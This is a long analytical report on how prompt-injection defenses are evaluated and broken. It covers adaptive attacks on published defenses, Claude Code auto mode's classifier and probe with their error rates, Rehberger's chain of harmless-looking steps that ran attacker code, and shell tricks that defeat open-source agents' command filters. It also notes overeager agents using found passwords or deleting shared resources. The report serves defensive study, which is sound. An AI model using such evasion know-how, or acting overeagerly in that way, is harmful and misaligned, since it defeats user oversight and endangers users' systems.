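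Defenses often do well on the published inputs because their developers worked with those inputs or similar ones. Many teams train a model or adjust a filter using known attacks, then count on it to generalize. Partial generalization is still useful in most of machine learning, but an attacker looks for the cases where the defense fails.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, had shown the same effect some months earlier. They built eight defenses, including filters, warnings in the prompt, a form of sandwiching and extra training, and tested them on two agents with 100 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark. Every defense they tested let through more than 50% of the attacks adapted to it. The original attacks had succeeded only 9% of the time against one of the agents, which used Llama 3 8B, even with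 no defense. A trained detector that caught 61% of the original attacks caught 1% of the adaptive ones on one agent and 10% on the other.

Zhan and colleagues used small models and assumed an attacker with full access to the internals of the agent and its defenses. *AutoDojo* (2026), a later benchmark, points out that their method can't be applied to proprietary models and that they covered only the simpler kinds of defense. Nasr and colleagues largely addressed these limitations by testing newer defenses and attacking commercial models without access to their internals.

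Neither study shows how much of an adaptive attacker's success comes from learning and how much comes from having more tries. By the repeated-attempts formula, more tries alone would raise the success rate. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML, separated the two. Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) attacked and defended in 21 scenarios, for a total of 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. The attacking model could see all earlier rounds, but the defending model started fresh each round.

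In the first round, attackers succeeded 0% of the time against Opus and GPT-5.4, and 1% against Gemini. After 15 rounds, the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and they were still rising. In a separate comparison on three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers with the same 15 tries but no memory won none. Most of the gain in those scenarios therefore came from learning from earlier attempts.

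The rates depend on how successes are scored. Also counting refusals that quoted protected text raised the total from 108 successes to 152. The abstract on ICML's site gives 15-round rates of 8.3% to 19.0%, somewhat above the later figures from Jain and colleagues. In both versions, a test that stopped after one round would have found almost no successful attacks.

### The same fault in image classifiers

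Researchers who defended image classifiers had already made this mistake. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture with changes too small for a person to notice. Attackers usually find these changes by following the gradient, which measures how slightly altering each pixel would affect the classifier's error.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, another machine learning conference. Seven of them made the gradient useless to an attacker, often unintentionally. Standard attacks failed because they had no useful gradient to follow, but input changes that caused errors still existed. The paper's attacks worked around this and defeated six of the seven defenses completely and the other partly, within the threat model each defense's own paper had set.

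The claims for adversarial training, which generates new attacks throughout a model's training and trains the model to withstand them, held up. Even so, the best classifier trained this way labeled only 47% of the attacked pictures correctly. Nasr and colleagues similarly conclude that training a language model against a fixed set of attacks doesn't give lasting robustness, and that the attacks have to improve along with the model.

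The mistake has also persisted in the older field. In 2024, a leading security conference accepted an image defense whose evaluation code contained a bug. *Yet Another Broken Defense* (Carlini, 2024) describes how changing one line of that code reduced the classifier's accuracy under attack to zero. The defense's developers proposed an additional component, which Carlini broke with another one-line change. Even people who know the problem well find it hard to avoid. David Wagner, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, later helped invent both StruQ and MetaSecAlign.

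### Do real attackers have this much access?

One objection to adaptive testing is that few real attackers get 800 attempts. A vendor can block a sender or an account after repeated failures, and each failed attack on a company risks discovery.

The number of attempts matters. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., November 2026) reports tests at Google DeepMind in which groups of cooperating agents searched for injections. The attacks succeeded against the most robust target, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, within 150 attempts in 13% of scenarios and within 320 in 34%. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes campaigns of 500 rounds against assistants guarding secrets. The strongest defenses that relied on a model held for 247 to 277 rounds and then failed almost completely. A strict limit of 100 attempts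 would have stopped those campaigns before these defenses failed.

Such a limit would have helped less against the attacks in the 2025 retest, where successful searches typically took 13 to 110 attempts, depending on the model and the defense. A vendor can also count only the attempts it sees. One winner of LLMail-Inject, Microsoft's public contest in attacking an email assistant, remarked afterward that "an attacker would test on their own accounts first", according to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025). Anyone can subscribe to most commercial assistants and practice without alerting the eventual victim.

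Jain and colleagues replayed successful sequences of inputs and found that they worked again 67% of the time on the same model and 12% of the time on a different one. An attacker who practices on a product that matches the victim's would therefore need few tries against the victim. Limiting attempts helps a company more if its setup differs from anything an attacker can buy.

Critics can also say that real attackers know less about the defense. MELON tests this directly because its protection partly depends on secrecy. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search defeated it 76% of the time with no information about how it worked, and 95% of the time with full information. The contestants weren't told about the defenses either, and still beat every challenge. In LLMail-Inject, many contestants succeeded even though they couldn't see the assistant's replies. Kurakin and colleagues found a modest benefit from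 secrecy. When they hid the target model's reasoning from the attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 73% of scenarios instead of 61%. These results greatly weaken the argument about knowledge, at least for products that outsiders can query. The argument about attempts is stronger, but a vendor that relies on it should state how many attempts it allows and explain how it enforces that limit.

### Is a defense useful if it only raises the cost?

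A defense that every determined attacker can beat may still deter less determined ones. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, calling filters a useful but limited component that blocks some unsophisticated attacks.

The contest results suggest how large the benefit can be. Against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in one scenario, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 6 attempts for an even chance without MELON and about 170 with it, which would deter many people. However, the contest figures are rough because skilled and unskilled contestants submitted in different proportions. On five of six models, a larger share of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard than without it, though the filter probably didn't help the attackers. The automated search, which was more consistent, needed a median of 20 attempts to get past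 MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro, up from 13 with no defense. Those medians cover only the scenarios where the search succeeded.

Seven more automated attempts take an attacker almost no effort. Protection of this size is worth having if it barely affects ordinary use, but MELON reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74% to 58%. Making attacks harder is a good reason to install a defense, but it doesn't support the original claims, because readers would take a success rate near zero to mean that attackers fail, when they succeed after a little more work. Inventors who want credit for making attacks harder could publish the number of attempts an attacker needs with and without the defense.

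### Limits within a session

Jain and colleagues also tested a defending model that retains earlier rounds. With the attacker's instructions unchanged, the success rate in three scenarios fell from 57% to 31%. When they adapted those instructions to a continuing conversation, the rate was only 15%. A model with access to a series of suspicious requests has more evidence of an attack than one that receives each request alone. Lakera, which sells security software for LLM products, likewise recommends monitoring a user's behavior throughout an interaction.

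This reply is strong for jailbreaks, because the attacker has to keep talking to the product. A vendor could end the session after several refusals or limit how many new sessions a person may open. The reply is much weaker for prompt injection. An attacker who emails ten employees reaches ten separate sessions, each with an innocent user. To connect them, the vendor would have to compare incoming content across users, which a session limit doesn't do.

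### How the inventors responded

None of the twelve teams seems to have published a rebuttal. Some of their members were also working on attacks. Chawin Sitawarin, one of StruQ's inventors, co-wrote the study that defeated it. Two of MetaSecAlign's four authors co-wrote a paper that fall about RL-Hammer, an automated attacker that got injections past GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5.

Meta, which makes PromptGuard, proposes a design rule in *Practical AI Agent Security* that doesn't depend on detecting every attack. Under this "Agents Rule of Two", inspired partly by Willison's lethal trifecta, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties: it reads untrusted text, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect injections, so the company evidently doesn't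 consider filters such as its own sufficient.

Other researchers have since confirmed part of the result. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a workshop paper, describes using AI coding assistants to study and attack three defenses, including Data Sentinel and MELON. Attack success rates rose by as much as 50% to 60%.

### How strong was the attacker?

An adaptive test can also be too weak, so a low attack success rate may only mean that the testers attacked badly. Data Sentinel's inventors had tried some adaptive attacks before they reported that it missed almost nothing, and the papers on the seven image defenses that failed in 2018 had also claimed that those defenses withstood adaptive attackers.

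Kurakin and colleagues measured how much the attacker's strength matters. Within 150 attempts, Gemini 4 Argon withstood every attack by three weaker Gemini models, but its resistance fell to 87% when Argon itself was the attacker. A vendor that had tested only with the weaker models could have reported a perfect score. Kurakin and colleagues turned off Google's separate filters and used harmless actions as the attacker's goals, so their figures describe the model alone and not Google's products. They also point out that most researchers withhold the code for their adaptive attacks for fear of misuse. Outsiders then can't repeat the tests, and the adaptive attack success rates that two vendors report may come from attackers of very different strength.

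Some newer papers deal with this more carefully. *AttriGuard* (2026) presents a defense that tries to work out whether the user's request or outside text caused each action, and bases its test on the attack by Nasr and colleagues. The test was repeated with 500 attempts instead of 200 to check that it hadn't stopped too early. The paper reports that attacks on older defenses improved noticeably, while the success rate against AttriGuard stayed the same. That is better evidence than a fixed test set provides, though it still comes from the defense's own inventors.

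*RAISED* (2026), which presents another training defense, makes a narrower claim that covers only fixed attacks. It also reports an automated adaptive attack, but in most configurations the attacker never succeeded and so had no successes to learn from. The paper states that a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" rather than reporting a success rate of zero.

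## Claude Code auto mode: no successes in 720 attempts, then a working attack

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files, runs commands and fetches web pages on a developer's own computer. At first it asked the user to approve most of these actions. Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, gives that decision to a classifier. Anthropic has published error rates and sample sizes for auto mode and paid outsiders to attack it. In one of those tests, all 720 attempts against each of three Claude models failed.

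On August 26, 2026, twelve days after Anthropic began making auto mode the default, Johann Rehberger published an attack that got past it in most of his runs. An earlier report of his led Microsoft to block image-based leaks from Copilot. His result and the finding of no successes in 720 attempts are probably both accurate, because the tests measured different things.

### A classifier in place of the user

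People stop reading prompts they see all day. Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Some users turned the prompts off. A sandbox is safer, but Anthropic considers it laborious because each new capability needs configuring and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

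Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may be overeager and go beyond what the user would approve, for example by using a password it found. It may misjudge what an action will affect, for example by deleting a shared resource it thinks is a test copy. An attacker may have planted instructions in something the agent read. The model may also pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic said in March it did not see in practice. Anthropic tuned the classifier for overeagerness and honest mistakes because it had real examples of those from internal testing.

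Fixed rules first allow low-risk actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier, a separate language model that works in two stages. The first stage outputs only yes or no and tends to block. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same information and makes the final decision. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

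The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text that tools return. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decisions, and text on a malicious web page can't reach it directly. But the classifier's input often doesn't show where a detail came from. If an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job or made it up.

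A second model, the probe, scans web pages, files and other tool output for text that looks like an attempt to take over the agent. When it finds some, it adds a warning, but the agent still receives the text. Both layers are best-effort protections because each depends on a model's judgment.

### The error rates of March 2026

Anthropic published these results with the design:

| Test set | Sample | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
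|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data thefts | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode bearable to use but less safe. Adding it cuts the number of harmless actions blocked from 85 to 4 in 1,000, but raises the number of synthetic thefts that get through from 18 to 57 in 1,000.

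The 17% is only about nine of 52 actions, so its 95% confidence interval, a range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 8% to 30%. The interval for the synthetic thefts is about 4% to 7%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterward, so the set excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed.

Anthropic called 17% "the honest number" and said that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

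In its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic promised only "less risk than skipping all permissions", which almost any working filter would provide. In the engineering post, it warned that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

### Opus 5 and the browser test

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on July 24, 2026, with a system card that covers prompt injection at length. In it, Anthropic warns against relying on fixed test sets, citing Nasr and colleagues' retest of twelve defenses. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against models using extended thinking, and in how many scenarios at least one attempt succeeded.

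| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40), probes only |
| Computer use | 200 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14), probes only |
| Browser | 10 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129), auto mode |

The coding and computer-use tests used Shade, a Gray Swan tool that improves its attacks through search and training. For coding, Shade refined its attacks on an earlier set of models and then tried the same scenarios on the new ones. Anthropic notes that real attackers rarely get to practice on the target's exact situation or make 200 attempts. However, Anthropic's public contest to attack Opus 5 was not yet running, so the system card has no results from it.

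The browser test behind The Decoder's headline about Opus 5 is the best evidence that auto mode itself adds protection. Roughly 400 of 1,290 attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded without auto mode, and one succeeded with it. For Mythos 5, the success rate fell from 29.7% to zero. These drops are too large to be chance. But the test ran in Claude Cowork, an office agent, and its attacks arrived through a browser.

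For coding, Claude Code's main use, the system card gives results with probes but none with the classifier on. With probes, attackers succeeded in 0.18% of attempts, but with 200 attempts they succeeded at least once in a tenth of the scenarios.

The day after the release, Willison (2026) quoted Boris Cherny of Anthropic calling Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". Results in the system card support this for computer use and for a Gray Swan test that replays 1,130 attacks from a public contest. In that test, the attack success rate at 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 16.5% for the most resistant model from another company. On coding and browser use without safeguards, however, the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5, with rates of 0.31% and 0.93%. In the card, Anthropic makes the narrower claim that Opus 5 is its most robust "Opus-class" model.

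### As safe as an average user

Anthropic expanded its claim in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published on August 7. It describes months of testing whether auto mode was "as safe or safer than an average user clicking through prompts", and reports that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure. New sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14.

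The main evidence for the comparison was an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the vendor that ran the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%).

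Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved. Testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%. Requiring approval from both would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. As testers tired, the share of dangerous commands they refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

The testers had little to lose, whereas a developer might look harder at a command that could wipe out a month of their own work. Anthropic's usage data weakens this objection, since real users reject just 3% of permission prompts. But most prompts concern harmless commands, so a low rejection rate doesn't show how many dangerous ones people let through. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they pay attention when a decision seems important.

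The 89% detection rate applies to commands that were obviously dangerous. Willison (2026) pointed out the next day, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, that this leaves 11% undetected. He accepted that auto mode is better than constant approval requests but asked for more independent confirmation, particularly on prompt injection. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop a malicious software package whose setup instructions look routine.

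Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the claim only weakly, because users choose a mode to suit the task and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If Anthropic's systems flagged auto mode sessions more readily for minor problems, the share with serious harm would be lower in that mode even if auto mode prevented nothing.

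One customer, Gusto, reported that the classifier blocked something in about 10% of sessions. Anthropic called this evidence of "real work", but false alarms alone could produce that figure. At the March false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block.

In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks it had withheld. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both groups, the miss rate fell from 12%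 to 7%.

The classifier also improved on attacks that Apollo withheld from Anthropic, which shows that it learned more than a list of examples. But Apollo had already run those attacks on the old version and didn't adapt them to the new one, so the pilot doesn't show how many attacks would get through if Apollo designed new ones around the improved classifier.

### What 720 failures can rule out

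Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, using 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. Each attack tried to cause irreversible harm, such as data theft or financial fraud, and each scenario was run ten times. With auto mode on, all 720 attempts failed against each of Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Attacks succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex with a similar reviewing layer.

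Anthropic stated several limits to the test. The attacks had been optimized against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the comparison. Both companies' agents used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, so the test left out the protections in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI had since released a new version of its reviewing layer, which could change OpenAI's result. Anthropic also wrote that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and still recommended personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

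A run of failures can rule out high success rates. The repeated-attempts formula puts the chance of no success in n independent attempts at (1 − p)^n, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With n = 720, the bound is about 0.4%. A higher success rate would probably have produced at least one success.

However, the ten runs of each scenario were probably not independent, because they repeat one attack on one task. If all ten always had the same outcome, the test would amount to 72 observations, and the bound would be about 4%. An attacker who planted such an attack where 1,000 agents would read it could then expect up to about 40 successes instead of about 4.

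The right bound lies somewhere between these two, and the system card helps to estimate it. In the browser test of Opus 5 without safeguards, about 48 of 1,290 attempts succeeded, all in 11 scenarios. If the attempts had been independent, the same overall rate would have produced at least one success in about 40 scenarios. The standard correction for such clustering divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ measures how strongly their outcomes are correlated. The browser figures imply a ρ of at least 0.35. If the runs in the Trajectory Labs test were equally correlated, 720 attempts would give about as much information as 170 independent ones, and the bound would be roughly 1.7%.

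The test reveals little about auto mode itself, because the three models resisted almost all of the attacks without it. When Trajectory Labs ran the same attacks with Claude Code's permission checks switched off, 0.09% succeeded, or about two in 2,160 across the three models. Even if auto mode had no effect, there would be about a one in seven chance of seeing no successes in another 2,160 attempts. The effect of a reviewing layer is easier to see with GPT-5.6 Sol, where the attack success rate was 19.03% without OpenAI's version and 5.83% with it.

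All these bounds apply only to attacks like the 72 in the sample.

### A chain of harmless steps

Rehberger used a different kind of attack, in which the user asked Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, to summarize a web page. The agent then took a series of steps that each looked reasonable and ended up running the attacker's code on the user's computer. Rehberger had counted on one of the model's safety refusals to lead to the next step. His code did only harmless things as a demonstration, such as opening the calculator. In one version, it started a second Claude Code session with its own access to tools.

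The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that he tried three variants five times each and that between 60% and 80% of the runs succeeded, which means three or four successes per variant. With so few runs, the true rates are very uncertain. Three successes in five are compatible with a true rate from 15% to 95%, and four in five with one from 28% to over 99%. If the variants were equally effective, the combined 10 or 11 successes in 15 runs would put the rate between about 38% and 92%.

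Even the lowest of these figures is well above the 4% bound, so Rehberger's attack can't be typical of the group of attacks that Trajectory Labs sampled. His percentage is not an estimate of how often attacks on Claude Code succeed, because he developed one attack until it worked and then measured it. One method that works more than a third of the time is still enough for an attacker. Rehberger called his results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive".

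Auto mode also blocked commands it should have allowed. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports that in a few runs, the agent noticed the compromise and tried to stop the malicious program, but the classifier blocked the command, even though it had let the program start.

Willison at first treated the attack as a prompt injection. On August 30 he added a correction, which he credited to a reader. The attacker had arranged the agent's surroundings so that its own ordinary decisions led to harm, and the model had never obeyed malicious instructions from the website. Willison suggested calling this a "confused environment attack".

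The correction helps explain why both layers failed. The probe looks for text meant to take over the agent, and this attack apparently didn't need any. The classifier judges actions against what the user asked for, and each action here was a plausible part of the task. It also doesn't receive the contents of the agent's downloads, because Anthropic withholds tool output to protect the classifier from injection. The attack got past both layers, although Anthropic had written in the system card that they "fail independently" because the probe checks incoming data and the classifier checks outgoing actions.

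Rehberger reported the attack to Anthropic, which told him that auto mode was working as designed. In his paraphrase, the rest of the reply described "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". Crosley adds, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, that Anthropic closed the report as "Informative". He also attributes to Anthropic the view that the real boundary is operating-system isolation combined with network traffic control, while The Next Web attributes that view to Rehberger. The attribution matters because only the vendor can commit to a boundary. Anthropic had made no public statement about the attack by the start of September.

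### Claims the attack refutes

Anthropic's employees made stronger claims informally than the company did in its official writing. Willison reports that Cat Wu of Anthropic, speaking about auto mode at a conference before the August announcement, said "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Her colleague Thariq Shihipar wrote on Twitter that the announcement should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta", after Willison's term for the combination he had blamed for EchoLeak. Rehberger's result refutes both statements on any ordinary reading, because his code ran with the user's rights, so it could read the user's files, and it contacted a server he controlled.

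The attack was within the scope of auto mode, because Anthropic's launch announcement had listed "malicious code execution" among the things the classifier checks for. This is true even if, as one could argue in defense of the statements, they concerned prompt injection and this attack was something else.

The attack also shows that the long list of actions auto mode blocks should be read as a description of what Anthropic instructs the classifier to block. Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation, as of late November 2026, lists downloading code and executing it under "Blocked by default". The same reading applies to what Anthropic calls "hard denies", such as sending secrets to an outside address, which the classifier "is designed to never approve". They are "hard" because a user's approval in the chat doesn't lift the block. The classifier still has to recognize the theft, and in March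 it missed 5.7% of synthetic thefts.

The Trajectory Labs result still holds, as does the bound for similar attacks. The comparison with an average user also holds, because Rehberger didn't test whether people reviewing the same steps would have caught the attack. They probably would have done poorly, since each step looked harmless. A user who rejected 3% of prompts at random would interrupt a chain of six approvals about 17% of the time, while 20% to 40% of Rehberger's runs failed for various reasons. To refute the comparison, someone would have to show that ordinary users stop such attacks more often than auto mode does.

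"Average user" is a low standard, though, because the testers caught fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. The March warning to careful reviewers still applies, and since August they have had to switch auto mode off to keep reviewing commands themselves. Users who previously skipped all checks have gained the most. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions used to start with all checks skipped.

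Before the attack, Anthropic had published auto mode's miss rates in March and repeated in August that risk remained. Its reply to Rehberger, which described auto mode as best-effort, is consistent with those statements. The reply is harder to reconcile with making auto mode the default, because most people who never change a setting will not read the error rates.

### Auto mode since the attack

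On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By late November, according to Anthropic, it was also the default in Claude Code's interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start with manual approval.

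The testers, flagged sessions and outside attacks in the August announcement all involved Claude Code, as Anthropic noted when it announced the October extension. The closest published evidence for the other apps is the browser test in Claude Cowork. An assistant that handles email and documents can cause harm in different ways from one that writes code, so the 89% detection rate may not hold for those apps.

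The documentation now warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". If a user says "don't push" in the chat, the classifier treats that as a reason to block pushes, but it can lose the instruction when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. For "a hard guarantee", Anthropic tells users to write a deny rule, which ordinary program code enforces in every mode. The rule matches commands as written, so it blocks only the commands its wording covers.

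Some later changes make auto mode stricter. When Anthropic's servers review actions but return no verdict on one, Claude Code refuses that action rather than running it unreviewed. New default rules cover more ways of reaching credentials and outside networks. The classifier now usually runs on Sonnet 5 instead of Sonnet 4.6, so the March error rates don't describe the current product.

A change to unattended runs has the opposite effect. In March, Anthropic wrote that when no user was present, Claude Code would end the run after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in total. According to the November documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. An agent misled by an attacker can therefore keep looking for an action that the classifier will approve.

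Rehberger and Willison both recommend running coding agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and keeping passwords and keys out of the agent's reach. Claude Code's sandbox works alongside auto mode, and by then it blocked network access by default. The agent has to name the hosts a command needs. If the classifier approves them, the sandbox opens only those hosts, and only for that command. The classifier can still approve the wrong host, but fixed rules prevent the command from sending data to hosts that weren't approved.

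## Open-source agents: command filters and security policies

Anthropic told Rehberger, in reply to his report, that auto mode was a best-effort protection. The makers of several open-source agents publish a similar warning that anyone can read before installing the software. The agents' source code is also public, so outsiders can test a claim on the program itself, which Copilot's customers can't do.

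### README, policy, documentation and license

An open-source project usually describes its security in four places. The README introduces the project on its front page. The security policy, normally a file named SECURITY.md, tells researchers how to report a flaw and which reports the maintainers will treat as vulnerabilities. The documentation explains the settings, and the license sets the legal terms.

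Software under the MIT License, one of the most common open-source licenses, comes "as is", without warranty of any kind, "express or implied". An express warranty is a promise the supplier makes, and an implied warranty is one the law adds to a transaction. Without this disclaimer, a README that describes a program as secure might count as an express warranty. The license also excludes the authors' liability for damages. The Apache License 2.0 has similar terms, but it lets a distributor sell a warranty separately.

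As far as local law permits, a user who relied on a false README claim gets no compensation, not even the capped amounts in OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial terms. That is reasonable for software people give away, and it doesn't affect whether the claim is true. But the practical consequences of a false claim then depend largely on the security policy, which the maintainers use to decide whether a failure deserves a warning and an urgent fix. The policy has the same function as the "Intent is to service?" column in Microsoft's Windows criteria.

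### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an assistant that runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can run commands, read files and send messages. As of September 2026, OpenClaw's *Security trust model* promises to support "one trust boundary per gateway", where a gateway is one installation. The software checks who may contact the agent, and everyone it admits can use the agent's powers. People who don't trust each other need separate installations.

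OpenClaw's maintainers close reports of "Prompt-injection-only chains without a policy, auth, or sandbox bypass" without action. An earlier version of the policy excluded prompt injection attacks altogether. Under the newer wording, an injection counts as a vulnerability if it bypasses one of the product's controls. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes such a case. A model influenced by an attacker could change settings that should have been protected, because the maintainers updated the list of protected settings by hand and it had fallen behind the software.

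OpenClaw leaves several precautions to users. Its *Prompt injection* page advises them to treat links and attachments as "hostile by default", keep secrets out of the agent's reach, run sensitive tools in a sandbox and choose the strongest recent model. To support the last point, it cites a contest with 272,000 attacks, in which the success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted as successful only if the agent both did the harm and hid it from the user, so the rates for harm alone may have been higher. The page also warns that adaptive attacks still often succeed.

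By default, the sandbox is off and the agent runs commands on the user's computer without asking. The maintainers call this "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". In May, OpenClaw told users on its trust page that dangerous commands require approval by default, and advised them to check that command execution was not set to "full" unless they intended it. In the September documentation, "full" is the default. The maintainers may have changed the setting in between, but a user who had read only the trust page would expect the agent to ask before running a dangerous command.

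The documentation has also become more reassuring. In February, OpenClaw (2026) told users that there is no "perfectly secure" setup. By October, OpenClaw's *Security* said, "Run on those defaults and you are in good shape". That sentence follows a description of who can reach the agent. The defaults are fairly strict about such access but much looser about what the agent may do after it reads a malicious web page.

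### Hermes Agent and OpenCode

Hermes Agent, made by the AI company Nous Research, is a similar personal assistant. Its approval gate compares each command with a list of dangerous patterns and holds any match for approval. In April 2026, Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy* (2026) called the approval system "a core security boundary" and counted a prompt injection that bypassed it as a vulnerability.

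Nous Research had reversed its position by May 31, when Open Agent AI Security (2026) quoted the new wording. The company now writes, "The only security boundary against an adversarial LLM is the operating system", and says the approval gate "catches cooperative-mode mistakes, not adversarial output". The policy excludes bypasses of the gate and prompt injection by itself, although the maintainers still welcome reports of both as ordinary bugs. It covers escapes from a container or other operating-system isolation, access by unauthorized people, and credential leaks through a mechanism that should have prevented them.

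The policy also covers behavior that contradicts the project's own documentation, which is a problem for the company because that documentation makes stronger security claims than the policy does. In November, Nous Research's *Security* still included command approval in an overview of "every security boundary". Nous Research's *Running Hermes on a Personal or Work Machine* states that Hermes "ships secure-by-default", and only near the end describes one of the controls as "a guardrail against an honest-but-wrong agent". By default, Hermes runs commands directly on the user's computer. According to the policy, anyone who uses that default while the agent reads the open web or incoming email is "outside the supported security posture" and should put the whole agent in a sandbox. This includes a new user who keeps the default settings and asks for a summary of a web page.

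OpenCode, a coding agent, has the bluntest policy. OpenCode's *Security* states that it "does not sandbox the agent" and that its permission prompts are "not designed to provide security isolation". It advises users who need isolation to run the tool in a container. The maintainers can't review every AI-generated security report, so they ban anyone who submits one. An out-of-scope list is partly a way to manage this workload, so it would be unfair to read every exclusion as an evasion.

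Other organizations can classify a flaw as a vulnerability even if the project does not. GitLab's *CVE-2026-9353* (2026) records a vulnerability in Skills Guard, the Hermes scanner for add-ons, and notes that the vendor did not respond. Under Hermes's current policy, Skills Guard is only a review aid, and bypassing it does not count as a vulnerability.

### GuardFall

Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, published on June 30, 2026, tests how well open-source agents control the commands they run. After finding a way around Hermes' approval gate, the company examined ten other popular agents. Its researchers ran prepared commands through each agent's filter code, then tried to complete attacks on working agents, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model.

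An agent runs a command by passing text to a shell, the program that interprets commands for the operating system. The shell rewrites the text before running it, so a filter that searches the original text for dangerous patterns inspects something different from what the computer executes. According to Adversa AI, a filter with thirty patterns handles this problem no better than one with three.

The Hermes policy gives a more general reason. The shell's language is Turing-complete, meaning it can express any computation, so no program can determine in advance what every possible command will do. A filter therefore has to miss some dangerous commands or stop some harmless ones.

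| How the agent controls commands | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Searches the text for patterns | Hermes Agent, OpenCode, Goose | Hermes failed on all five types of test, OpenCode missed 16 of 16 commands, Goose 22 of 23 |
| Splits the command into parts, then searches | Cline (optional filter), Roo Code | Cline missed 2 of 13, or 8 of 13 in a looser setting; Roo Code missed 4 of 18 |
| Has no filter and asks the user | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | No protection once the user turns on automatic approval |
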